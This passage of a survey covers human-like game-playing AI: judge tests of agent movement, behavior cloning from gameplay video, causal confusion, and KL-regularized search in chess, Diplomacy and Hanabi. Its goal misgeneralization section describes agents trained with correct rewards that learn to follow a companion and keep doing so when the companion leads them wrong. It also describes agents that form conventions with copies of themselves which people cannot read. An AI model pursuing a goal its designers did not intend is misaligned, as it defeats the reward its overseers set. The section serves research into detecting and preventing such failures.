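The researchers recruited 50 online judges for each earlier agent and 92 for the new, reward-shaped agent. Each judge compared six pairs of videos. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50%, the result expected from guessing. The median was 83% for both earlier agents, so a typical judge got five of the six pairs right. It was 50% for the reward-shaped agent, the only one to pass. All three agents reached their targets in about 12 seconds, so the judges were not simply reacting to a difference in skill.

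The judges' written reasons mentioned smooth movement, a clear sense of purpose and avoiding obstacles. The new reward terms had targeted much of this. The agent passed without a reward for resembling recordings of people. It no longer had the faults that gave the earlier agents away. That is enough to convince someone watching a short clip, but it does not mean that the agent chooses its route as a person would. The test could also have missed a small difference. When Milani and colleagues repeated the analysis on random groups of 50 judges, the confidence interval ran from 44% to 63% on average.

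### Comparing habits

Short clips reveal little about how someone plays a whole match. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) compares the habits of human players and an AI agent in Bleeding Edge, an online combat game with two teams of four. The agent learned by behavior cloning from about 7,900 hours of human play. It predicted a person's button presses and joystick movements from the screen alone.

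The researchers then looked for situations in which players had a choice, such as whether to attack or run away when a healthy enemy was nearby. They used these choices to place players on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or exploiting what they already knew, and playing alone or with others. Human players differed widely on the first two scales and often engaged with teammates and opponents. The AI agent played much more uniformly and mostly alone.

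Part of this contrast arises because the human data on fighting and fleeing came from 123 people, while a single network produced all of the AI play, in one-minute clips. But the same would be true of a game that filled its matches with copies of one network. The pooled training data came from people with many different personalities, and this agent's objective didn't require it to pick one personality and keep to it.

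Training a separate agent on each person's play is one possible remedy. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025) tried this in a tactical war game. Most agents died about as often as the player they imitated, but they copied attacking tactics less accurately. The study had few participants, so its estimates are uncertain.

Habits also help check whether an imitator still behaves like a person in unfamiliar situations. Shoresh and Loewenstein (*Modeling the Centaur*, 2025) paired the Maia network for players rated 1900 with Leela, an engine trained by self-play, to play as a team against Stockfish. When the two disagreed, a random draw decided whose move to play. The team could therefore reach positions unlike those in the human games Maia had learned from.

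In 10,000 disagreements, Maia still showed most of the human biases that Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for. It preferred captures and checks more than Leela did, castled more often, and favored moving its knights, bishops and queen. People are said to overlook backward moves and moves at the sides of the board. Maia made fewer moves at the sides than Leela but showed no aversion to moving backward. These results are moderately reassuring for studies that use Maia in place of a human teammate. However, they only compare Maia with Leela. No people played the same positions, so the results cannot show how accurately Maia would have predicted human moves.

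### Letting models of real players meet

If models capture individual players well, games between two models should resemble games between the two people. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested this with eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained a base network of the same type as Maia-3 on games that involved none of the eight. He then modeled each player from their games against other opponents and withheld all 1,609 games the eight had played against one another.

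Hanna compared two ways of modeling a player. The first replaced the network's rating embedding with one learned for that player. The second took the base network's five most likely moves and adjusted their probabilities to suit the player's style. For each of the 28 possible pairings, he simulated 10,000 games and compared them with the real ones using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

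| Models | Distance for results | Distance for openings |
|---|---|---|
| Base network playing both sides | 0.164 | 0.554 |
| Personal embeddings | 0.150 | 0.537 |
| Adjusted top five moves | 0.163 | 0.437 |

The first method came closer to the real wins, draws and losses. The second came much closer to the real openings but did not improve the match to the results. A combination that Hanna tried after seeing these figures kept most of both gains, with distances of 0.152 and 0.444. A model can therefore resemble a person closely in one respect but no more than a generic player does in another.

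The gain in openings depended on matching each model to the right person. Of the 40,320 ways to assign eight models to eight names, the correct one matched the real openings best for the second method, but it ranked only 8,096th for results.

The remaining distances are hard to interpret because each pairing had only 25 to 131 real games. With so few games, even a perfect model would have scored well above zero. Hanna estimated that chance alone would produce a distance for openings of about 0.32 with the second method and 0.38 with the base network. Some of the second method's apparent improvement may therefore come from its openings being easier to estimate from a few games.

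The way the models chose moves also affected the results. Because the base network had learned from players of all strengths before training on elite games, Hanna used Stockfish to make bad moves less likely. A move's probability relative to the best candidate fell by a factor of about seven for each pawn's worth of value it lost. The simulated games therefore reflect Stockfish's evaluations as well as the players' habits. The models also could not resign or agree to a draw.

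### Simulated players for testing games

Game studios test levels before release with simulated players, which may not need to match individual human moves. A designer who wants to know whether a puzzle is too hard needs the pass rate, the share of players who will complete it. An agent can play quite unlike a person and still be useful if it struggles on the same levels as people do.

Making the agents varied does not by itself make them representative. Luo, Li and colleagues point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that agents with unusual styles can be good at finding bugs, but that designers should not treat them as a model of real players without checking them against separate human data.

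*Predicting Game Difficulty and Engagement Using AI Players* (Roohi, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 ways of predicting pass rates and the share of players who quit after trying a level, using 168 levels of the mobile puzzle game Angry Birds Dream Blast. The agents used reinforcement learning, tree search, or both. Combining the two gave the best predictions on the hardest levels. An agent's best runs also tended to predict human pass rates better than its average runs did.

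An alternative is to train on recorded human moves, as an earlier team did to estimate the difficulty of tile-matching puzzles. But Roohi and colleagues note that this takes a lot of player data, which a studio does not have for an unreleased game.

The players who reach a late level also differ as a group from those who started, because many have quit along the way. *Predicting Game Difficulty and Churn Without Players* (2020) therefore combined the results of AI play with a simulated population of players. These simulated players differ in skill and persistence, and they can learn, get bored and quit. The combination predicted pass rates and quitting better than AI play alone, without training a separate agent for each type of player.

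A less skilled agent can predict human results better than a more skilled one. *Estimating player completion rate in mobile puzzle games using reinforcement learning* (2023) compared several ways of training an agent for another puzzle game. Training in two steps produced the most skilled agent, but the results of an agent trained in one step correlated best with real players' completion rates. The study ranked levels by difficulty using roughly the best 5% of the agent's runs, and it covered about 60% of the game's mechanics.

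## Copying players from video, and learning the wrong cue

Chess websites record every move, so researchers can download millions of games with the positions and moves already paired. Video games rarely leave such a record. People post huge amounts of gameplay online, but an ordinary video shows only the screen, not which buttons the player pressed.

Behavior cloning otherwise works much as it does in chess. The network receives screen images instead of a board and outputs keyboard, mouse or controller actions instead of a move. It also acts far more often. A program that acts 20 times a second makes 12,000 choices in ten minutes.

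### Recovering the missing actions

One solution is to infer the actions from the video. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) did this at OpenAI for Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to predict the action taken at a given moment from the video before and after it.

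An inverse dynamics model infers a player's action from the frames before and after it, which is much easier than predicting what the player will do next. If a block breaks in the later frames, the player was probably mining it. The model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy and identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. Baker and colleagues used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to predict the inferred actions from past frames alone.

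The resulting agent, VPT, could chop down trees, make planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 actions. It built 0.19 tables per hour, while the paid players built 5.44. Baker and colleagues then trained it further with rewards for each item needed to make a diamond pickaxe. It made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while people with the same aim succeeded in 12%. An agent trained from scratch on the same rewards received almost no reward, so VPT had learned skills from imitation that trial and error alone did not produce.

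Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used videos that already show the player's actions. Some players display a picture of a controller in a corner of the screen, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a model to read the actions from the picture. In tests against recorded inputs, the model identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames but was less precise on the joysticks.

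NitroGen discarded segments in which players were inactive more than half the time, because a model trained on all the footage did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. As with Maia's clock filter, the choice of data is part of the objective, and the model learned from footage in which players wait less than they normally do.

NitroGen takes a single screen image and outputs the next 16 controller actions. Adding past images did not help. Without training on any particular game, it completed some tasks in a range of 2D and 3D games, and it did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have memorized.

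Magne and colleagues also tested whether this training helps with a new game. They left one action role-playing game out of the original training data, then trained NitroGen on 30 hours of that game. Compared with the same network trained on those 30 hours alone, NitroGen's success rate was 52% higher in combat, 25% higher in navigation and 5% higher in tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so a rise from 25% to 38% would be a 52% gain. The skills NitroGen learned from other games seem to be mostly ones that many games share.

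A third approach is to record the actions directly. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) paid experienced players to record more than 8,300 hours of play. They released the data and a family of models called Pixels2Play, which play in real time on a home computer, whereas Magne and colleagues paused the game while NitroGen computed its next actions.

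| | VPT | NitroGen | Pixels2Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Minecraft | Over 1,000 | Over 40 |
| Hours of play | About 70,000 | 40,000 | Over 8,300 |
| Source of the actions | Inferred by a model | Read from on-screen controllers | Recorded directly |
| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.15 to 1.2 billion |

In a simple shooting game, the largest Pixels2Play model landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 24 for the smallest. The researchers also watched videos of the models playing four commercial games, without knowing which model was which, and preferred the largest. But they judged only the best of three attempts from each starting point, so the videos are better evidence of what the models can do than of how reliably they do it.

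### How small errors add up

A cloned agent learns from situations that people got into. If it makes a small mistake, such as brushing against a wall, the next image may be unlike anything in its training data. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from the situations it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch between training and play distribution shift, and *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) notes that it is commonly cited as the method's main limitation.

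Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of leaving familiar situations and never finds its way back. The chance that it is still on track after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 20 actions a second, 100 steps last five seconds. Much lower error rates only postpone the problem:

| Chance of leaving per step | On track after 5 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
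| 1% | 37% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 30% | Almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 89% | 30% |

This calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover. If an agent with the 1% error rate also has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step, it spends about 91% of its time on track in the long run. If its chance of getting back is only 1%, it spends half its time off track. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as making fewer mistakes. But skilled players rarely get stuck, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery.

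Yue and colleagues collected such examples on purpose by having a person watch a trained model play. When the model got stuck or behaved strangely, the person took over, steered it back to a normal situation and returned control. They trained on only the person's actions from these sessions, which made up less than 1% of the data. The idea comes from DAgger, a 2011 method that collects expert demonstrations in the situations the agent itself reaches.

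The problem persists. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, trained a small network on the 475 hours of Pixels2Play data from the 1996 shooter Quake. In 40 two-minute attempts at the first level, it always got past the opening rooms but never finished. It died in 33 of them, and the videos repeatedly showed it fixated on nearby walls or water. The human recordings included recoveries from similar positions, but the players turned in different directions.

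Malyshau also gave the smallest Pixels2Play model and NitroGen five attempts each. Neither finished the level, and both typically made less progress than the specialized network. Five attempts are too few to rank the systems. NitroGen was also at a disadvantage because Malyshau had to translate its controller actions for Quake and left out jumping.

### Predicting from the wrong cue

An agent can also fail because it learned to rely on the wrong information. Suppose a player changes which keys they are pressing once a second on average. At 20 frames a second, a model that repeats the player's previous action will predict the next action correctly 95% of the time. But it would be useless as a player, because if it started out standing still, it would never move.

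This is an example of causal confusion, in which a model predicts an action from something that accompanies it instead of from its cause. The cue can also be a side effect of the action. In an example Yue and colleagues take from a 2019 paper, a model learns to drive from recordings that show a brake light. The light is on in most frames where the driver brakes, so the model may learn to brake when the light is on. It will then fail to brake for a new obstacle, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

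The first version of Pixels2Play had this problem. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) report in *Pixels to Play* that the model predicted recorded actions well but played poorly until they hid its past actions from it. But a model that cannot see its past actions also cannot learn some patterns in human play. In the racing game Need for Speed, for example, players can shift into gear at any point during the countdown, and they become more likely to do so the longer they have waited. Magne and colleagues had to remove a more obvious shortcut by covering the on-screen controllers in NitroGen's training videos, so that the model could not read the player's actions from the picture.

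Yue and colleagues later restored past actions to Pixels2Play's input, because this made it hold keys for several frames as people do. They found that a larger dataset and a separate network for decoding the actions greatly reduced the copying. To investigate why scale might help, they built a toy version of the brake-light problem. A network received two useful signals, whether an obstacle was present and whether the brake had been on a moment earlier, and three signals of random noise. The correct rule was to brake exactly when there was an obstacle.

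Suppose an obstacle stays in place for ten frames. The brake light is misleading only in the first frame with the obstacle, when the light is still off, and the first frame after the obstacle has gone, when the light is still on. Only these two frames show that the driver is responding to the obstacle and not to the light. A larger dataset has more such frames. In the experiment, deeper networks learned the correct rule faster, while the simplest type of network made no progress even though it could represent the rule.

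Nobody knows the correct rule for playing a real video game, so Yue and colleagues measured only how much a model's predictions depend on the images it sees. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from another scene in the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and used KL divergence to measure how much the predictions shifted. If a model merely copied past actions, its predictions would barely change. They tested four model sizes and five amounts of data, up to about 7,000 hours. The shift generally grew with model size and amount of data, except when data was very scarce.

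Scale therefore seems to make models rely more on the screen. But the score does not measure whether they rely on the right part of it, so a model that brakes in response to a brake light on the screen could score highly. The score also kept rising after models began to overfit and got worse at predicting new recordings. By the paper's fitted curve for the largest model, halving the remaining avoidable error in predicting keypresses also takes about 19 times as much data.

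Better prediction doesn't always lead to better play. Yue and colleagues trained one model on their own recordings plus about ten times as much video with inferred actions. It predicted actions much better than a model of the same size trained without the extra video, but the judges did not clearly prefer its play. Malyshau found that longer training and a longer visual history improved predictions but did not reliably get the agent further through the level.

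### Following the wrong leader

No amount of data can separate two cues that always appear together. If the brake light had come on at the same moment as every obstacle, braking for the light and braking for the obstacle would both have fit every frame. The same ambiguity can affect which goal an agent learns to pursue. This is called goal misgeneralization, as in the earlier CoinRun example, where the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

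*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a 3D world in a particular order. The order changes between episodes, and the agent is not told what it is. It receives a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative reward for a wrong one. During training, it had an expert companion that always visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the expert and scored well.

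The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as skillfully and kept collecting negative rewards. The agent could observe these rewards, so if it had learned the intended goal, it could have stopped following and tried other spheres. But it had learned to follow its companion, and training had ended.

| What the agent pursues | Result with the expert | Result with the anti-expert |
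|---|---|---|
| The correct order | High reward | High reward once it finds the order |
| Staying with the companion | High reward | Negative reward |

The reward correctly penalized wrong spheres in both training and the test, so rewriting it would not have helped. The problem was that training included only the case in the first column of results, where both goals earned a high reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the accompanying paper, distinguishes this from a loss of ability. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. With the anti-expert, it could still navigate well but went to the wrong spheres. A natural remedy is to train with more varied companions, including some that are wrong.

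Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyze how often training needs to include cases where the companion is wrong. Suppose each episode is scored from 0 to 1, and the companion is wrong in one training episode out of 1,000. Always following the companion then lowers the average score by at most 0.001. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so it may stop at one that is this close to the best and still follows every companion.

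Their alternative is to choose training situations by regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score there. A second program searches for situations where regret is high. If the agent always followed its companion, the program would keep choosing bad companions until the agent stopped following them blindly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible will also do nearly as well as possible at the intended goal in any mix of these situations. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also requires designers to generate situations that reveal a wrong goal and to reward the agent correctly in them.

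The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Most were trained on one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score for each object predicted which one the agents chose more often in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores.

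The agents tended to pursue objects with the same shape as their goal more than objects with the same color. After training on a second goal, they also still preferred some features of the first, even when the second goal lacked those features. These were small networks in simple mazes, but many game-playing agents also learn in stages. VPT, for example, learned first from general videos and then from rewards. Correct rewards in the last stage may not erase what an agent learned to pursue earlier.

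### What recordings leave out

Another difficulty for an imitator is that its training data does not include the player's goal. When a Minecraft player stacks blocks into a wall, the video does not show whether the player is building a house or a shelter for the night. VPT can continue with actions that are likely in either case, but Baker and colleagues note that nobody can ask it to perform a specific task.

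Yue and colleagues tried to fill this gap by asking a commercial AI model to watch the recordings and suggest instructions the player might have been following, such as "move toward the skull gate". In one Quake maze, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without any text, Pixels2Play consistently failed to press all three. Pressing a button takes up so little of a recording that a model can miss it and still predict the rest well. When told to press the red button, Pixels2Play completed the maze much more often.

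Newer datasets include more of this information. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) pairs recordings from 21 big-budget games with instructions that cover different lengths of time. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) avoids human recordings and trains its main model on about 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations from Minecraft and Roblox. Demonstrations generated for a known task remove the need to guess the goal, but they do not show how people play.

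An instruction inferred from a video is a guess, and it is least reliable when the player fails. If someone walks past a treasure chest, they may have decided to leave it or may not have noticed it. An AI that imitates the player can copy the path without knowing which happened, but an AI that helps the player should point out the chest only if they didn't notice it.

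## Combining human-like play with playing to win

Chess recordings also leave out the player's goal, but it is easy to guess, since nearly everyone wants to win. Designers can therefore give an imitator that goal in addition to the recordings. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) does this with a method called piKL, which lets a program play to win but penalizes it for choosing moves that people rarely play.

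### A price for unusual moves

piKL starts from an anchor policy, a model such as Maia that learned to predict human moves. Let h(a) be the probability that the anchor gives to action a, and let u(a) be the action's utility, such as the chance of winning after it. piKL looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/h(a)).

The first sum is the average utility, and the second is the KL divergence from the anchor. The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of that divergence.

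To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a. Per unit moved, this gains u(a) − u(b) in utility and adds λ[ln(π(a)/h(a)) − ln(π(b)/h(b))] to the penalty. At the best policy, no such change can help, so the gain must equal the added penalty for every pair of actions. That is only possible if u(a) − λ ln(π(a)/h(a)) is the same for all actions, which gives

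π(a) = h(a) × e^(u(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, piKL multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility.

In the three-move position, the anchor assigns probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% to moves A, B and C. The moves have utilities of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.70 if an expert plays the rest of the game.

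| λ | Plays A | Plays B | Plays C | Wins if an expert continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 55% | 35% | 10% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 52.7% | 35.6% | 11.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 38.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.02 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 70.0% |

Lowering the temperature favors the most popular move, A, while lowering λ favors the best move, C.

### From one decision to a whole game

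In a real game, an action's utility depends on what happens afterward. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues estimate it with the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. At each position, the search next tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × h(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Jacob and colleagues take h(a) from a network trained on human games, so the search keeps returning to moves that people like.

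Jacob and colleagues build on a 2020 proof by Grill and colleagues that this procedure approximately maximizes the average result minus a KL penalty, with λ roughly equal to c/√N. The constant c, which normally controls how widely the search explores, therefore also controls how close it stays to human play. This penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the anchor to the program, but Jacob and colleagues found that the direction mattered little in practice. The Minecraft human model that combined cloning with tree search also used piKL.

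This kind of tree search does not work in Diplomacy because everyone moves at once. In this board game, seven players fight for control of Europe by writing secret orders for their armies and fleets and revealing them together. An order can support another player's unit, and players can rarely win without such help. Researchers usually study the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

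For each turn, piKL takes up to 30 likely actions per player from an imitation policy and simulates hundreds of rounds. In each round, all seven players choose an action, and the program calculates how well each alternative would have done against the others' choices. Actions that would have done well become more likely in later rounds. This is called regret minimization because it reduces how much a player loses by not having chosen a better action. With piKL's penalty added, the probabilities approach those given by the formula above, with each action's average result as its utility.

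### Whether search helps to predict people

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues left tree search out of Maia because it made the predictions worse. Simulating just ten continuations per move lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues used the same Maia networks with 50 continuations per move and found that search could raise accuracy:

| Network and players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
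|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go network, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Accuracy probably fell in the earlier tests because they used a standard engine's settings and so let the search stray too far from human play. Accuracy also falls in Jacob and colleagues' results when c is low, but by less than 5 points at every setting, so other differences between the searches probably mattered too.

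Search helps most with strong players, and the best value of c is lower for them. For players rated 1900, the gain rose from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games. One would expect this if strong players calculate more, especially when they have time to think.

Search also makes the imitators much stronger. With c = 2, Maia 1900 and the Go network each scored about 88% against the same network without search, counting draws as half a win. With c = 0.5, they scored 94% and 96%, but predicted people less accurately than they did without search. A designer can therefore use search to improve both strength and prediction up to a point, beyond which further gains in strength make prediction worse.

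### Why a penalty can raise the score

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues entered one copy of piKL in games against six copies of the anchor. An equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| Same search, no penalty | 46.5% |

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the anchor and played much better. With λ = 0.001, it was better than unregularized search at both winning and predicting people. Jacob and colleagues report advantages of about 5% and 6%, although the scores in the table differ by slightly more.

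In the chess tests, a weaker pull toward human play always made the program stronger. In Diplomacy, however, a penalty for unusual moves can raise the score, because a good move depends on what six other players are about to do. piKL applies the penalty to all seven players in the rounds it simulates, so it predicts that the others will move roughly as people would. That prediction was bound to be accurate in this test because the opponents were copies of the anchor. In a mixed pool of eight programs, piKL's advantage was smaller, with a score of 32.9% against 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty.

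*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why self-play alone does not solve this problem. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play leads to a strategy that does not lose on average to any opponent. There is no such guarantee in games that require cooperation, because players can cooperate in many ways and people use only some of them. For example, a program that learned to communicate by talking to copies of itself would almost certainly not speak English.

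The same can happen without words. Suppose two allies can capture a province by both attacking from the north or both from the south, and 90% of people choose the north. Self-play could settle on either, since the program's copies will always match each other. If it settles on the south, the program will match a human ally only 10% of the time.

### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues' method, DiL-piKL, replaces the single λ with a range of values. In each simulated round, it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 to represent uncertainty about whether that player mostly follows common habits or mostly calculates.

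A mixture of λ values also allows more bad moves than a single λ does. Suppose half of the players in the three-move position have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.02. Together they play C 56% of the time and A, the weakest move, 26% of the time. If all players had λ = 0.07, they would play C just as often but A only 18% of the time.

The program chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001, so it plays mostly to win while predicting that others will play like people. On the first turn, it uses larger values of λ to make its openings more varied and humanlike.

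Bakhtin and colleagues combined this search with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Because every player in its training games used the penalized search, Diplodocus learned to judge positions assuming that strong but fairly humanlike players would play on from there. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.1 and 0.01, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.1 and 0.0001.

The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Two other programs also took part. DORA had learned by self-play without human data, and BRBot had learned the best response to opponents who play exactly like the imitation model. The ranking covers the 43 people and programs that played at least five games.

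| Player | Games | Average score | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

Diplodocus played at least as well as the experts in this group, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best people, or even BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot comes mainly from games among programs, where its two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had overfitted to the imitation model, which makes bad moves more often than people do.

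Three expert players also reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each chose versions of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most humanlike and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which versions. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. The expert who praised Diplodocus-Low considered Diplodocus-High the most humanlike but also the program they would least like to work with, because it seemed to play only for its own gain.

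### Learning the correction from human games

Taking logarithms turns piKL's formula into a sum:

ln π(a) = ln h(a) + u(a)/λ + a constant.

piKL corrects the anchor's prediction by adding a bonus in fixed proportion to utility. *Matilda* also adds a correction to a human model, Maia-3, but learns from recorded games how large the correction should be. It evaluates Maia-3's 16 most likely moves with Stockfish and passes the results to a small network that adjusts each move's score. The network is trained only to predict the moves people played, so Stockfish's evaluations affect the scores only as far as they improve those predictions. The corrections all start at zero, so *Matilda* is identical to Maia-3 before training.

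For players rated above 3000, *Matilda* raised move-matching accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2% and reduced the average prediction loss by 21.9%. The loss fell by 4.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by about 0.5% for those between 2500 and 2800. *Matilda* had no Stockfish evaluations for most games below 2800, so the small gains there do not show that search is useless for predicting weaker players. Jacob and colleagues found a benefit from search at a rating of 1900.

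A separate experiment gives better evidence that Stockfish was responsible for the improvement. It compared two versions trained on the same games by players rated above 2800, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced the loss by 2.3% for players between 2800 and 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. In a similar experiment in Go, search made almost no difference for strong amateurs but reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals. The gain was similar for games from 2014–15 and 2025, so it probably doesn't come from professionals memorizing computer moves.

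*Matilda* still favors the engine's moves too much in some positions. When players above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move, Matilda's loss was 34.5% lower than Maia-3's, but when they chose another move, it was 3.8% higher. Its predictions were therefore better on average but worse for the moves on which strong people and engines differ.

### Choosing λ and trusting the anchor

A value of λ means nothing without the scale of the utilities. If the three-move table counted wins as 50, 56 and 70 instead of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.70, λ = 1 would make the program play C almost every time. Jacob and colleagues needed much larger values in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with scores up to 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The table shows the results when two copies played together and sampled their moves:

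| Hanabi policy | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search without a penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

One sensible way to choose λ is to match human strength. At λ = 10, the Hanabi program scored 15.2, close to the average of 15.9 in the human games it learned from, and predicted people at least as well as pure imitation. But pure imitation scored low largely because it sampled its moves. When the same network always played its top choice, it scored 19.7 without any search.

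The penalty measures distance from the anchor rather than from human play itself, so the anchor's errors carry over. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, piKL will never play it, however good it is. An anchor for elite chess is especially hard to build. In the raw Lichess data for players above 3000, *Matilda* found that 76% to 98% of the moves came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A model trained to imitate all of those moves would mostly have learned to play like an engine. Even Maia-3 becomes unreliable above 2600, because all of its training games above that level share one rating group. In one test position, raising both players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of Maia-3's top move from 65% to 27%.

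Even with a perfect anchor, a small λ allows an occasional move that almost no person would find. Suppose only one person in 1,000 would play a certain move, but it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points over the usual move. With λ = 0.01, piKL plays it 96% of the time. If such a move is available in one position out of 100, playing it lowers move-matching accuracy by at most one percentage point. Yet about a third of 40-move games would contain at least one such move, and a single one may decide the game or reveal that a program is playing.

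Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far piKL can drift, but that limit does not rule this out. The KL divergence is eventually at most the range of possible utilities divided by λ. With utilities from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which still allows a program to always choose an action that people take once in 22,000 tries.

Adjusting λ also cannot make up for the wrong utility. Suppose a helper in the three-move position uses λ = 0.1 and an expert's win rates as the utility, but a weaker partner plays the rest of the game. They win 46.9% of the time, compared with 49.3% if the helper had just imitated people. With the partner's win rates as the utility and the same λ, they win 50.8%.

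## Training an agent to be a good partner when both sides know the goal

The helper at the end of the previous section had the right goal, winning, but assumed the wrong kind of partner. Cooperative games isolate this problem. Both players want a high score and both know it, so designers can use the score as the reward. But an agent's score in training depends on who it trains with, and designers want the agent to score well with a person.

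### Why copies make poor practice partners

The simplest way to train an agent is self-play, in which its partner is a copy of the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play prepares an agent better for human opponents than for human teammates. Suppose an agent in a competitive game chooses the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent might get 7. In a cooperative game, the same agent would choose an option that earns the team 8 points with a perfect partner, but the team might get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

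An agent can also be a bad partner without making a mistake, because it may follow conventions that it shares with its copies but not with people. The Diplomacy program, for example, always attacked from the south because its copies did too. In Hanabi, a hint can only tell a player which of their hidden cards have a certain color or number. Some agents that trained together used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A copy responds to this correctly, but a person would think the hint was about red or yellow cards.

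*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collected published scores, out of 25, for many Hanabi programs.

| Program | With a copy | With unfamiliar programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
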